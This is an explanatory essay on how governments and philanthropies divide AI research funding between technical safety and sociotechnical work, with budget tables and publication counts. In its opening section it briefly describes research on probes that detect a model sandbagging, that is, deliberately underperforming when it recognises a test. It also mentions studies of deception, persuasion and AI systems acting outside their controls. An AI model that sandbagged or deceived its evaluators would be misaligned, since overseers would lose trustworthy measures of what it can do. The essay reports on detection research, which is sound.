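# How public funders should divide money between technical AI safety and sociotechnical AI research

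## What are technical safety research and sociotechnical AI research?

Technical safety research is work on artificial intelligence (AI) systems themselves that aims to stop them from causing serious harm. Sociotechnical AI research is the study of how AI systems, people and institutions affect one another. Governments and philanthropic foundations fund both, often from the same budgets, so they have to decide, openly or by default, how much each gets.

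Technical safety research has several branches. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Interpretability research studies what goes on inside a model. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) describes its mechanistic form as reverse-engineering a model's internal circuits to understand how it computes. Robustness research tries to keep a system behaving well under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. Capability testing measures what a model can do, especially what it could help malicious users do.

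*The Missing Variable* (2025) defines a sociotechnical system as one whose social and technical elements depend on each other in complex, changing ways. The system includes operators, organisational structures and work routines as well as software. Sociotechnical AI research in this sense covers harms in use, fairness, effects on jobs, and governance (the laws, standards and institutions that steer AI). Some classifications are more detailed. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers and offered them four categories: technical, sociotechnical (psychology, fairness studies and other social science), governance (policy, law and economics) and normative (philosophy). A funder using only two categories would count governance as sociotechnical and would have to classify philosophy case by case.

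### Four projects

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes one interpretability project in *Our Research Agenda* (2025). Its researchers are testing linear probes as a way to detect sandbagging, where a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms. To build a probe, researchers typically record the activity inside a model while it gives honest and dishonest answers, then fit a simple classifier that separates the two. If the classifier still works on new cases, it could flag a model that hides what it can do, even when its written answers look innocent. The institute wants to compare such probes with methods that read only the model's outputs.

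The institute also tests whether models could help with cyberattacks. By the time of that agenda, it had built more than 80 automated tests, with tasks that rise in difficulty to roughly the level of a security expert. It also had human experts probe the models by hand, because automated tests often fail to show the most a model can do. In a later comparison, the AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent open-weight models (models that anyone can download), performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier.

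The sociotechnical study *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examines recruiters' choices at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Since 2023, an algorithm has offered recruiters a list of candidates for each vacancy, which they can look at or skip before searching a database of more than 180,000 CVs themselves. Across 58,765 vacancies, the study divided the selection rate for women by the rate for men, so 1 means parity. The ratio was 0.70 for the algorithm's top suggestions alone, 0.81 for recruiters who skipped the list, and 0.85 for those who looked at it first. Recruiters chose whether to use the list, partly by how hard the job seemed, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may partly reflect the kind of vacancy. An audit of the algorithm alone would have found the 0.70 ratio but not whom recruiters went on to contact.

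Researchers can study emotional reliance on chatbots by asking users directly. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes a survey of 2,028 people in the UK. A third had used AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction, nearly 10% did so weekly and 4% daily, according to eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy*. These figures don't show whether chatbots harm users. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) offers better evidence because it surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI again after about a year. It links sustained use to lower well-being through reduced contact with other people. However, only 439 of the original 1,182 respondents took part again, and they may differ from those who dropped out.

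Methods are a poor guide to whether a project is technical safety research or sociotechnical research. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) relies entirely on code and data. It analyzes 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers, all of which used screening algorithms from one vendor, pymetrics, and computes how each applicant would have fared at jobs they never applied for. With all positions pooled, no racial group's selection rate fell below four-fifths of the highest group's, the threshold below which US regulators begin to scrutinize hiring. But in about one in ten individual positions, the selection rate for Black applicants did fall below that threshold. The study is sociotechnical because its question is what happens to people when many employers buy from the same vendor.

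### Safety and ethics, future and present

The division between technical and sociotechnical research partly overlaps with the divisions between safety and ethics and between future and present harm. People often treat the first division as equivalent to one of the others, but exceptions are common enough for this to mislead a funder.

"Safety" and "ethics" name two research communities that publish largely separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the safety community to philosophers who feared that a superintelligent machine could end human life, and the ethics community to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. Their research interests only partly reflect these origins. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that most mechanistic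 interpretability work appears only in safety papers, and participatory work with affected people almost only in ethics papers. But both communities study how to explain a model's decisions, build sound benchmarks and govern AI. Ethics researchers also do technical work, including a great deal of mathematics on the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

Some safety researchers also make sociotechnical arguments. David Krueger, a safety researcher whose main concern is human extinction, argued in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* that the problem is largely one of incentives, because safety costs a developer a lot but benefits everybody, so developers will invest too little in it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that equating safety with preventing catastrophe marginalizes bias, privacy and economic harms, which plainly belong in the field on a broad definition.

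The survey by Bo and colleagues shows that whether a risk is present or distant has little to do with whether the methods for tackling it are technical or sociotechnical. They asked researchers to rate ways of tackling several risks. For biased decisions in courts, medicine and hiring, which respondents saw as a largely present problem, the technical options included fairness constraints in a model's training, and the sociotechnical options included an analysis of how AI-assisted decisions had affected people. For human extinction, which they saw as distant, the technical options included mechanistic interpretability, and the sociotechnical options included interviews with teams whose own systems had behaved in worrying ways.

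| Project | Kind of research | Community | Harm in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes for deception inside a model | Technical | Safety | Mostly future |
| Tests of cyberattack skill | Technical | Safety | Present and future |
| Fairness constraints in a hiring model's training | Technical | Ethics | Present |
| Field study of recruiters and a hiring algorithm | Sociotechnical | Ethics | Present |
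| Survey of emotional reliance on chatbots | Sociotechnical | Both | Present |
| Interviews with teams about early signs of lost control | Sociotechnical | Safety | Mostly future |

If a foundation that cares most about present harm moves its money from technical to sociotechnical work, it could end up dropping the research on fairness constraints and funding the interviews about loss of control.

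### Border cases

Some projects are hard to classify as either technical or sociotechnical. Uplift trials, for example, measure how far AI helps people do dangerous tasks. The AI Security Institute planned trials in which unskilled participants attempt cyber tasks, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. These trials use behavioural science methods, with human subjects and a comparison group, but they are capability tests because their purpose is to find out how dangerous a model is. A funder will therefore call them technical if it sorts projects by purpose, but not if it sorts them by method.

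Persuasion experiments are even harder to classify. The AI Security Institute published large ones in *Science* on what makes conversational AI persuasive. One can read the results as facts about models (how persuasive they are) or about people (how easily a machine persuades them), and the institute uses both readings. In a related experiment, people play a game in which they try to work out whether their chat partner is deceiving them. The institute describes it as a way to protect users from manipulation and as evidence about one of the steps that lead to loss of control.

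Some technical research supports governance. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) calls for watermarks and audit logs, software that would help a court establish what caused a harm. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger criticized safety researchers for doing too little technical work to support governance. Splitting the budget in two may not help, since each side can regard such work as the other's job.

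Systemic safety is the most difficult category, because the UK made a whole grant programme out of it. The term means protecting society, including the systems and infrastructure where organisations use AI, from the risks of deployment. *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, the guidance for applicants from the AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025), contrasts this with model safety, which tries to make the models themselves safer. The institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* gives an example. A capability test shows how well a model can support a cyberattack, while systemic work examines how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to such an attack and how to make it less vulnerable.

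The AI Security Institute told applicants in its guidance that the grants would fund sociotechnical research, but the 20 winning projects, listed in its *Strengthening AI resilience*, only partly fit that description. Queen Mary University of London leads a project on what workplaces need in order to counter systemic risks, while Imperial College London leads one on running AI models confidentially and securely. An Oxford team is studying AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending emails and making bank transactions. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, the team aims to produce new evaluation methods, a map of the agents' weak points and, eventually, certification. This is technical safety research, even though the programme is labelled systemic. Judging by titles alone, between six and nine of the 20 projects study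 AI systems more than the places that use them, so counting the whole programme as either technical or sociotechnical would misstate how the UK divides its funding.

The literature also uses these labels inconsistently. Curtis and colleagues list better interpretability among their sociotechnical proposals. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) includes in that category 32 papers that treat alignment as a matter of safety constraints, and some of those constraints amount to training a model to refuse harmful requests. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from an international group of experts, puts research on societal resilience in the same chapter as monitoring AI systems.

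A more radical objection is that the division makes no sense. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the International AI Safety Report for defining safety mainly by a model's outputs. On this view, harm arises from how a model interacts with its users and surroundings, so all safety is sociotechnical. This seems largely right as an account of how accidents happen, but it helps a funder less, because a deception probe and a year-long survey still need different people, equipment and reviewers, and somebody has to choose between them.

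The most workable rule is probably to sort projects by their main question. A project is technical if the answer would be a fact about an AI system, and sociotechnical if it would be a fact about what happens among people and institutions once they have the system. Under this rule, most uplift trials just barely count as technical, audit logs for courts count as sociotechnical, and funders would have to sort the systemic safety grants one by one. Sorting by researcher would not work, since 77 of Bo and colleagues' 93 respondents identified with more than one area. Persuasion experiments are borderline under any rule, so a careful funder would report them separately to let outsiders see how much the split depends on them.

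### The decision

A public funder, meaning a government body or philanthropic foundation that pays for research in the public interest, has a fixed sum for AI research over the next few years. It must decide how to divide that sum between technical safety research and sociotechnical research to do the public the most good. In making this decision, it faces the dispute between safety and ethics, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe as partly a struggle over scarce resources, including funding.

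The question of how to divide money between the two fields is easy to confuse with two others. One is how much to spend on both fields in total, which weighs them against other uses of the money, such as hospitals. The other is how much to spend on safety relative to capabilities (making AI more powerful). Most sociotechnical research falls on the same side of that comparison as technical safety research. Someone who believes both fields deserve ten times their current funding still has to divide this year's budget between them.

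Three ideas from economics and finance can help funders divide the money. The first is marginal return, the benefit from the next pound or dollar spent on a field, which can differ greatly from the field's importance. If a foundation has already funded every good interpretability proposal it received, the next £100,000 spent there will fund a weak one, however important interpretability is.

Additionality is the research that would not have happened without a grant. A grant for a cyber test that an AI company was about to run anyway adds nothing, except perhaps independence. Companies may pay for sociotechnical research as well as technical work. One of the two researchers behind the Danish hiring study has a post at Jobindex, so the company probably paid part of the cost of a study that makes its own algorithm look bad.

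A portfolio is the whole set of projects a funder supports, judged together. Two projects can be worth more in combination than separately. For example, a test showing that a model can help attack a power grid is more useful to a government that also knows which parts of the grid would fail. Two projects can also duplicate each other, and a funder who scored each application separately would then pay twice for much the same knowledge.

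## How do governments and philanthropies divide the money now?

None of the funders described below publishes how it divides its budget between technical safety and sociotechnical research. Outsiders have to estimate the split from budget lines and press releases, and the result depends heavily on what they count as sociotechnical. Britain is the best place to try, because its government announced new money for both kinds of work in a single package in October 2026.

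The table lists the main programmes. The sums outside Britain come from funders' announcements between 2022 and early 2026, and some of those programmes may have grown or closed since. Some rows overlap because the AI Security Institute pays for grant schemes partly out of its own budget, so adding up the amounts would count some money twice.

| Funder and programme | Amount | Period | Purpose | Class |
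|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, AI Security Institute, basic budget | £240m | April 2026 to March 2030 | Model testing, research | Mixed, mostly technical |
| UK, AI Security Institute, extra money | £120m | Not stated | Model testing, research, technical standards | Mixed, mostly technical |
| UK, Alignment Project | £27m | From 2025 | Grants for alignment research | Technical |
| UK, Systemic AI Safety Grants | About £4m (first round) | From 2025 | Protecting society from the risks of deployment | Mixed |
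| UK, Challenge Fund | £5m | From 2025 | Misuse, failures in critical systems | Mixed |
| UK, research on AI and jobs | £10m a year | No end date stated | Effects on jobs and industry | Sociotechnical |
| UK, AI Economics Institute | £23m | Three years | Productivity, jobs, incomes | Sociotechnical |
| UK Research and Innovation, AI programme | £1,584m | April 2026 to March 2030 | AI research, skills, adoption, company growth | Unclear, mostly neither |
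| UK, Responsible AI UK | £31m (later £35m) | May 2023 to March 2028 | Responsible AI across disciplines | Mixed, mostly sociotechnical |
| UK, Safeguarded AI | £59m | From 2024 | Mathematical safety guarantees | Technical |
| US, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20m | From 2023 | Safety of machine-learning systems | Technical |
| US, Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies | $16m | From 2024 | Ethics and social effects of new technologies | Sociotechnical, not only AI |
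| Canada, AI Safety Institute | C$50m | Five years from 2024 | Research on AI risks | Mixed |
| EU, AI Office safety tender | About €9m | From 2025 | Risk assessment for the AI Act | Mixed |
| Singapore, Digital Trust Centre | S$50m | From 2022 | Trust technologies, AI testing | Mostly technical |
| Coefficient Giving, call for proposals | About $40m | 2025 | Technical safety research | Technical |
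| Schmidt Sciences, AI safety science | $10m | From 2025 | Testing and understanding models | Technical |
| Humanity AI | $500m | Five years from 2025 | Democracy, work, education, culture, security | Mostly sociotechnical, not all research |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25bn | No end date stated | Curing disease, AI resilience | Unclear |

### The AI Security Institute

In October 2025, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) allocated the AI Security Institute £66m for that financial year and £60m for each of the next four. DSIT describes this in a footnote as enough to maintain current operations, although a flat £60m will buy slightly less each year as prices rise. A year later, the government promised the institute another £120m for testing, research and technical standards, without giving a period (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan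 for AI*, 2026). If the institute spends the additional money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its annual budget will rise from £60m to £100m.

Most of this money goes to technical work. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes the institute's job as understanding both the capabilities and the impacts of advanced AI, and the same budget funds its cyber tests and its research on persuasion and emotional reliance. Neither DSIT nor the Treasury breaks that budget down by subject.

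The institute's grant schemes are easier to sort. The Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on alignment, opened in July 2025 with £15m and had reached £27m by February 2026, including £5.6m from OpenAI. The first round of Systemic AI Safety Grants came to about £4m. The Challenge Fund has £5m and offers up to £200,000 per project for research on subjects such as misuse and failures in critical systems, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The Alignment Project therefore accounts for three-quarters of the roughly £36m in these three schemes. The technical share must be higher, since several of the systemic safety projects are also technical.

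### Research on jobs and the economy

The clearest sociotechnical item in the October package is £10m a year to study how AI will change jobs and industry and how Britain should prepare. That is a sixth of the AI Security Institute's basic budget and a tenth of the budget it may soon have.

The UK government may be spending more than £10m a year on the economics of AI. It also funds the AI Economics Institute, a joint unit of the Treasury and DSIT. According to the government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), the unit will collect data on which firms adopt AI, study particular occupations and groups of workers, and model the effects on the whole economy, including how incomes are shared out. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports £23m for the institute over three years and lists the £10m a year separately. But the two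 descriptions are so alike that the £23m could be part of the £10m a year, so the three-year total is either £30m or £53m.

Either way, this money covers only one branch of sociotechnical research. Researchers studying how courts use risk scores, or what happens to people who rely on a chatbot for company, would have to find funding elsewhere.

### UK Research and Innovation

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's largest public funder of research, assigns £1,584m to AI over the four years to March 2030 in its *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*. Of this, £1,133m is for government and societal priorities and £452m is for helping companies grow (the parts don't quite sum because of rounding). The yearly amount more than doubles over the period, from £244m to £524m, so UKRI probably still has to decide how to spend much of the money.

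UKRI's strategy for this money lists "championing responsible and trustworthy AI" as one of six priority areas but gives no sum for it. A sum would still be hard to classify, because the priority covers technical research on assurance, safety, explainability and bias, as well as "social measures for effective and responsible deployment". When UKRI launched the strategy, the amounts it named were up to £137m for using AI in science, up to £250m for cloud computing and £36m for a supercomputer in Cambridge. It had announced all three before, and none is for technical safety or sociotechnical research.

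In the first call for proposals under the new programme, UKRI is offering up to £10m over two years for research on explainable AI, meaning systems whose decisions people can understand. This research is mostly technical, and UKRI justifies it by new market opportunities as well as by safety. The call is a pilot worth well under 1% of the programme, so it is weak evidence of how the rest will be spent.

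The unlabelled money matters because there is so much of it. If UKRI spent 5% of its AI programme on sociotechnical research, that would be £79m, more than the budget for the government's new research on jobs and the economy, even on the higher count. The same amount spent on technical safety would be more than the whole budget of Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another public funder.

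UKRI's older programme, Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), does have a budget. According to the University of Cambridge's (2023) summary, the call offered £31.2m in total, including a single award of up to £25m, for work from May 2023 to March 2028. Three research councils (engineering, arts and humanities, and social science) and UKRI's business arm backed it. RAi UK now puts UKRI's investment at £35m and has committed more than £17m of it to projects. The total investment averages £6m to £7m a year, about a tenth of the AI Security Institute's basic budget. The programme is due to end two years before UKRI's current budget period does.

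### Sorting the October package

The October package shows how much the split depends on definitions. Comparing its items requires a common period, because the research on jobs has a yearly budget, the AI Economics Institute has a three-year budget, and the other main items are lump sums with no stated period. The three financial years from April 2027 to March 2030 are a reasonable choice, because they run to the end of the government's current spending plans. Over that period, the jobs research comes to £30m and the AI Economics Institute to £23m, and the lump sums count in full if the government spends them by the end of it.

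The second step is to remove spending that is plainly industrial policy. *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) lists £60m for investing in British AI companies, £60m for a scheme that buys research and development from them, £18m for a chip design academy and £30m for local partnerships that support businesses and train workers. EconoTimes also lists a £15m challenge prize, which brings the total to £183m.

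What remains is £532m:

| Item | £m over three years | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, extra money | 120 | Technical, apart from its societal research | Technical, apart from its societal research |
| Research on AI and jobs | 30 | Sociotechnical | Sociotechnical |
| AI Economics Institute | 23 | Sociotechnical | Sociotechnical |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | Neither | Sociotechnical |
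| Cyber defence | 154 | Neither | Sociotechnical |
| National Agentic Security Unit | 40 | Neither | Sociotechnical |

The last two rows include money that the Chancellor, John Healey, announced on Budget day. According to *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026), he added £24m for cyber security in public services such as hospitals and schools, and £40m for a unit to detect and respond to AI systems that act outside their intended controls. Including the industrial policy, the list comes to £715m, which fits Koopman's figure of more than £700m. The list leaves out up to £200m in support from OpenAI and Anthropic for the biosecurity laboratory, because that support consists of computing, model access and technical help, not cash.

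The narrow definition classifies research by its main question. The broad one also counts all systemic safety as sociotechnical. Cyber defence for hospitals fits the broad definition, and so does a laboratory that monitors for new pathogens, if it is built partly because AI could help someone make one.

No official figure exists for how much the AI Security Institute spends on its own research on persuasion and society, so the calculation below uses two alternative assumptions: that none of the institute's money goes to this work, or that a fifth does. The fifth is only an illustration, but it seems plausible because the institute's agenda is mostly about dangerous capabilities and how to control them.

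| Definition | Institute's societal share | Technical (£m) | Sociotechnical (£m) | Sociotechnical share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | None | 120 | 53 | 31% |
| Narrow | One fifth | 96 | 77 | 45% |
| Broad | None | 120 | 412 | 77% |
| Broad | One fifth | 96 | 436 | 82% |

These figures cover only new money. The institute already had £180m for the same three years, and including it lowers the narrow share to 15%, or 32% if a fifth of the institute's work is societal. If the £23m for the AI Economics Institute is part of the jobs money, the lowest figure falls to 9%. The sociotechnical share could therefore be anywhere from less than a tenth to four-fifths, depending on what is counted.

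The critic would have the better case, because most of what the broad definition adds is laboratories, software for finding security flaws, and operational teams. Biologists and security engineers will get nearly all of that money, and little of it will pay for research into how people and institutions respond to AI. The money may be well spent, but it belongs in a third category. A funder that counts it as sociotechnical could conclude that it has supported sociotechnical research adequately when it has barely funded any.

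The National Agentic Security Unit is the hardest item to classify. Detecting rogue AI systems is close to technical safety research, and some of the unit's £40m will presumably pay for developing new methods. If the full £40m counted as technical, the narrow share in the first row would fall from 31% to 25%, and the broad share in the last row from 82% to 74%. The timing of the institute's money matters more. If the institute took six years to spend its extra £120m, only half would be spent in this period, and the share in the first row would rise to 47%.

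### The United States

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's academic computer science and social science, has run programmes that fit the two kinds of research fairly well. In 2023 it opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20m partnership with the philanthropies Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures that funds computer scientists working on the safety of systems that learn from data. In January 2024 it and several other foundations launched Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies, a $16m programme that brings ethical and social questions into the design of new technologies, not only AI.

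Sorting grants by programme title can be misleading, as an earlier NSF programme, Fairness in AI, shows. It began in 2019, when NSF and Amazon each pledged up to $10m. Many of the grants went to computer scientists developing ways to measure or reduce bias in algorithms, so those projects count as technical under the main-question rule, even though the programme's name sounds sociotechnical.

In April 2025 NSF began ending grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, including work on diversity, equity and inclusion and work on misinformation. By the summer it had ended more than 1,500 grants across science, many of them in science education and unrelated to AI. A federal court then ordered it to restore those held by researchers at the University of California.

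Nobody can say exactly how much AI research this removed without reading and classifying the grant abstracts, because NSF's list of ended grants does not mark which ones concerned AI. But it is fairly clear that sociotechnical research was at greater risk, since studies of discrimination by algorithms or of how false claims spread online were exposed to both of NSF's criteria in a way that a project on verifying neural networks was not.

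The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 set similar priorities. It called for federal investment in interpretability, control and robustness, and for the US standards agency to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk. It also proposed a research hub at the Department of Labor to study AI's effects on work. Economic effects thus remained an acceptable subject, much as in Britain, but fairness did not. The plan gave no budgets for these proposals.

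In January 2026, Congress approved $8.75bn for NSF for 2026, a smaller cut than many researchers had feared. The administration had proposed cutting the budget from about $9bn to $3.9bn. The approved budget did not restore any of the ended grants or set a share for either kind of AI research.

### Canada, the European Union and Singapore

Canada set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50m over five years. About C$27m of this goes to a research programme at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. The programme funds work on alignment, misinformation and synthetic content. The budget that created the institute also set aside C$50m to retrain workers whom AI might displace. Because this second sum doesn't fund research, the two equal figures don't represent an even split between technical and social research.

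The European Union's research programme, Horizon Europe, spends far more on AI than Canada does, but it spreads the money across health, industry, computing and many other themes. The division is clearer in a much smaller contract from the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act on the most powerful models. In 2025 the office offered about €9m for outside help with assessing those models' risks, split into six lots. Three cover loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and the others cover manipulation, sociotechnical risk, and software for testing AI agents. Few public funders have given sociotechnical risk a separate budget line. The contractor for that lot will still be helping to assess models, though, so much of the work may be technical.

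Singapore put S$50m into its Digital Trust Centre in 2022 and made the centre its AI safety institute two years later. The centre works mainly on technology for trustworthy data and AI, including ways to test models, so its research is mostly technical. In January 2026 the government announced more than S$1bn for public AI research up to 2030, with responsible AI among its priorities. Like UKRI, it did not say how much would go to that priority.

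### Philanthropies

Philanthropic funders are more specialised than governments. In February 2025 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40m on them over five months. It invites proposals on AI governance separately. Schmidt Sciences, also in February 2025, gave $10m to 27 projects on the science of AI safety, mainly on testing and understanding models.

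On the sociotechnical side, Humanity AI, a coalition of ten US foundations that includes MacArthur, Ford and Mozilla, pledged $500m over five years in October 2025 to give people more say over how AI develops. Its themes are democracy, education, culture, work and security. At $100m a year, it is bigger than any of the technical programmes just described. But it also pays for advocacy, the arts and help for schools, so its size doesn't show that philanthropy favours sociotechnical research. If a fifth of its money went to research, that would be $20m a year, half of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on technical safety in five months.

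The OpenAI Foundation could outspend all of them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation committed $25bn to curing disease and to technical solutions for what it calls AI resilience. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1bn over the following year, and it added jobs and the economy to its list of causes. Resilience could mean research on AI models, biological defences or help for institutions under strain, so the resilience grants will need to be sorted item by item, like the British package. If 2% of that $1bn went to research on jobs, it would match what the British government plans to spend on the subject over about a year and a half.

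None of these sums includes what AI companies spend on their own safety research.

### What the funders' labels leave out

Funders seldom label grants as technical or sociotechnical. UKRI sorts its AI money by industrial sector and by whether it supports public priorities or companies. Outsiders could once roughly estimate the split from each research council's spending, because the engineering council funds mostly technical work and the social science council funds little of it. This is harder now because, under its new system, UKRI can break down only its curiosity-driven research by council, and the grants for which it gives council figures make up less than 9% of its total budget.

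Grants that let researchers choose their own topics also fund AI research, but this research doesn't appear in any AI total. Over four years, UKRI has set aside £1,170m for such grants in engineering and physical sciences, £281m in economic and social research and £167m in arts and humanities. A sociologist who uses one to study chatbots is doing sociotechnical AI research, and a computer scientist who uses one to study robustness may be doing technical safety research. The engineering budget is more than twice as large as the other two combined, but most of the AI projects it funds probably have nothing to do with safety.

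Joint funding can also be counted twice. OpenAI's £5.6m for the Alignment Project could appear in lists of both the company's giving and British public programmes, and the philanthropic money in NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems could be double-counted in the same way. Philanthropies also give general support to research centres. A centre that does both technical and sociotechnical work can spend such a grant on either, and the funder may not know the split.

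These figures are budgets and pledges, not actual spending. DSIT and UKRI both warn that what they spend may differ from their published figures, because they now move money between years and programmes more freely. A small programme that is slow to recruit could lose part of its budget this way without anybody announcing a cut.

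## What does each field produce, and what do its studies cost?

Published papers give a rough idea of what each field produces. Existing counts sort papers into "safety" and "ethics", so a funder has to work out how those categories match technical safety and sociotechnical research before using the totals.

### Safety overtakes ethics

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) analysed 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences are mainly technical and three specialise in ethics and society. The study used a language model to classify each paper as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, based on its title and abstract. A second pass removed papers that treated safety or ethics as a side issue, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

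Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, but their share stayed between 5% and 7% because the conferences were growing fast. Safety first passed ethics in 2025, by a narrow margin. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports a similar rise in a separate count at three machine-learning conferences, from 0.3% in 2019 to 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in the part of 2026 it covers. Both counts used DeepSeek models to read abstracts, so they may share some errors.

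Silva and Oduro also recorded how the researchers worked. A paper can use several methods, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
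| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Safety researchers rely almost completely on automated metrics, which are scores that a computer calculates, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses. Most ethics researchers do too, and only about one ethics paper in ten studies people. Fairness accounts for 42% of the ethics papers and privacy for 23%, and much of that work consists of algorithms. Only 183 papers are mainly about governance and law, 58 about labour and data work, and 25 about AI in the public sector. Counting all 4,226 ethics papers as sociotechnical would greatly overestimate how much sociotechnical research these conferences publish.

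Silva and Oduro report that 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Their definitions explain part of this gap. They define ethics as research on harms to people and groups, and they don't count a mention of catastrophic risk alone as a social harm, so an abstract about preventing human extinction might not count. Within safety, the share ranges from 2% of interpretability papers to 22% of papers on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

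Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers are mainly about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Silva and Oduro see a mismatch between the catastrophes that safety researchers warn about and the work they publish. They may be partly right, but each paper has only one main topic in this count, so a paper on detecting deception could be counted under interpretability. Much of the work on dangerous capabilities also appears in reports and blog posts rather than papers. The AI Security Institute's cyber tests, for instance, could cost a lot without adding any papers to the count.

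### Why the counts disagree

Roytburg and Miller covered the same years at twelve conferences and found 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 that mixed the two. Their safety and ethics counts are nearly equal, whereas Silva and Oduro found almost two ethics papers for every safety paper.

The main reason is that the two studies define safety differently. Roytburg and Miller count robustness and verification as safety, while Silva and Oduro reserve the term for work on highly capable systems and catastrophic risks. Silva and Oduro compared the two sets of labels on 4,317 papers that appear in both datasets. They classed 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers as ethics, but only 27% of the safety papers as safety. They classed most of the remaining safety papers as reliability or general machine learning.

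The studies also searched for papers differently. Roytburg and Miller kept papers that matched at least one of 216 keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. In a test on papers they had labelled by hand, the keywords matched 91% of safety papers but only 80% of ethics papers, whose vocabulary varies more. Silva and Oduro instead used a model to screen every abstract. The studies also used different lists of conferences, and Roytburg and Miller included workshop papers.

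Finally, Roytburg and Miller had no 2025 papers from NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, because the proceedings weren't yet available. Those conferences supplied 43% of Silva and Oduro's 2025 papers, and 59% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers came from that year. Roytburg and Miller's count therefore misses much of the recent boom in safety research, while their broader definition raises their safety total.

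ETO, a research-data project at Georgetown University, used a still broader definition, searching the English-language scholarly literature for anything commonly linked to AI safety. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 such articles appeared from 2018 to 2023. That is about 20 times Silva and Oduro's six-year total, but only about 2% of AI research.

Conference papers are a particularly poor record of sociotechnical research. Conferences are a main place for computer scientists to publish, but economists and sociologists mostly use journals, legal scholars use law reviews, and some of the most influential work appears in books. Silva and Oduro trace AI ethics partly to Safiya Noble's book *Algorithms of Oppression* and to a 2019 article in *Science* about a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. Their method would miss a similar new book or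 journal article.

A count of conference papers would also miss a lot of technical safety research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety, so they added preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Nobody knows which field a conference count underestimates more, so the ratio of safety to ethics papers is weak evidence of the ratio in research as a whole.

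### How separate are the communities?

A funder that shifts money between technical and sociotechnical research could expect many researchers to change topics if the same people did both, but if they form separate communities, the shift mostly means paying different people.

Roytburg and Miller tested this by linking researchers who had written papers together. Among the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers in their dataset, 83.1% of links stayed within safety or within ethics. Random pairing would have kept about half of the links within one side, so researchers strongly prefer to work with others in their own community.

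The 83.1% figure needs careful interpretation, however, because 51% of authors in the network had mixed records. Roytburg and Miller's percentages for each side are consistent with the overall figure only if every author counted belongs to safety or ethics, so they must have either excluded the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. If they excluded them, the figure describes only the more specialised half of the network. But "mixed" is a broad label, since a paper needed only one keyword from each list to receive it.

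Roytburg and Miller's best-known result is weaker. In the abstract, they attribute more than 85% of the connections between the fields to 5% of papers, although their detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Almost all of this concentration comes from a few researchers having very many co-authors, which would be true even if the fields were not divided.

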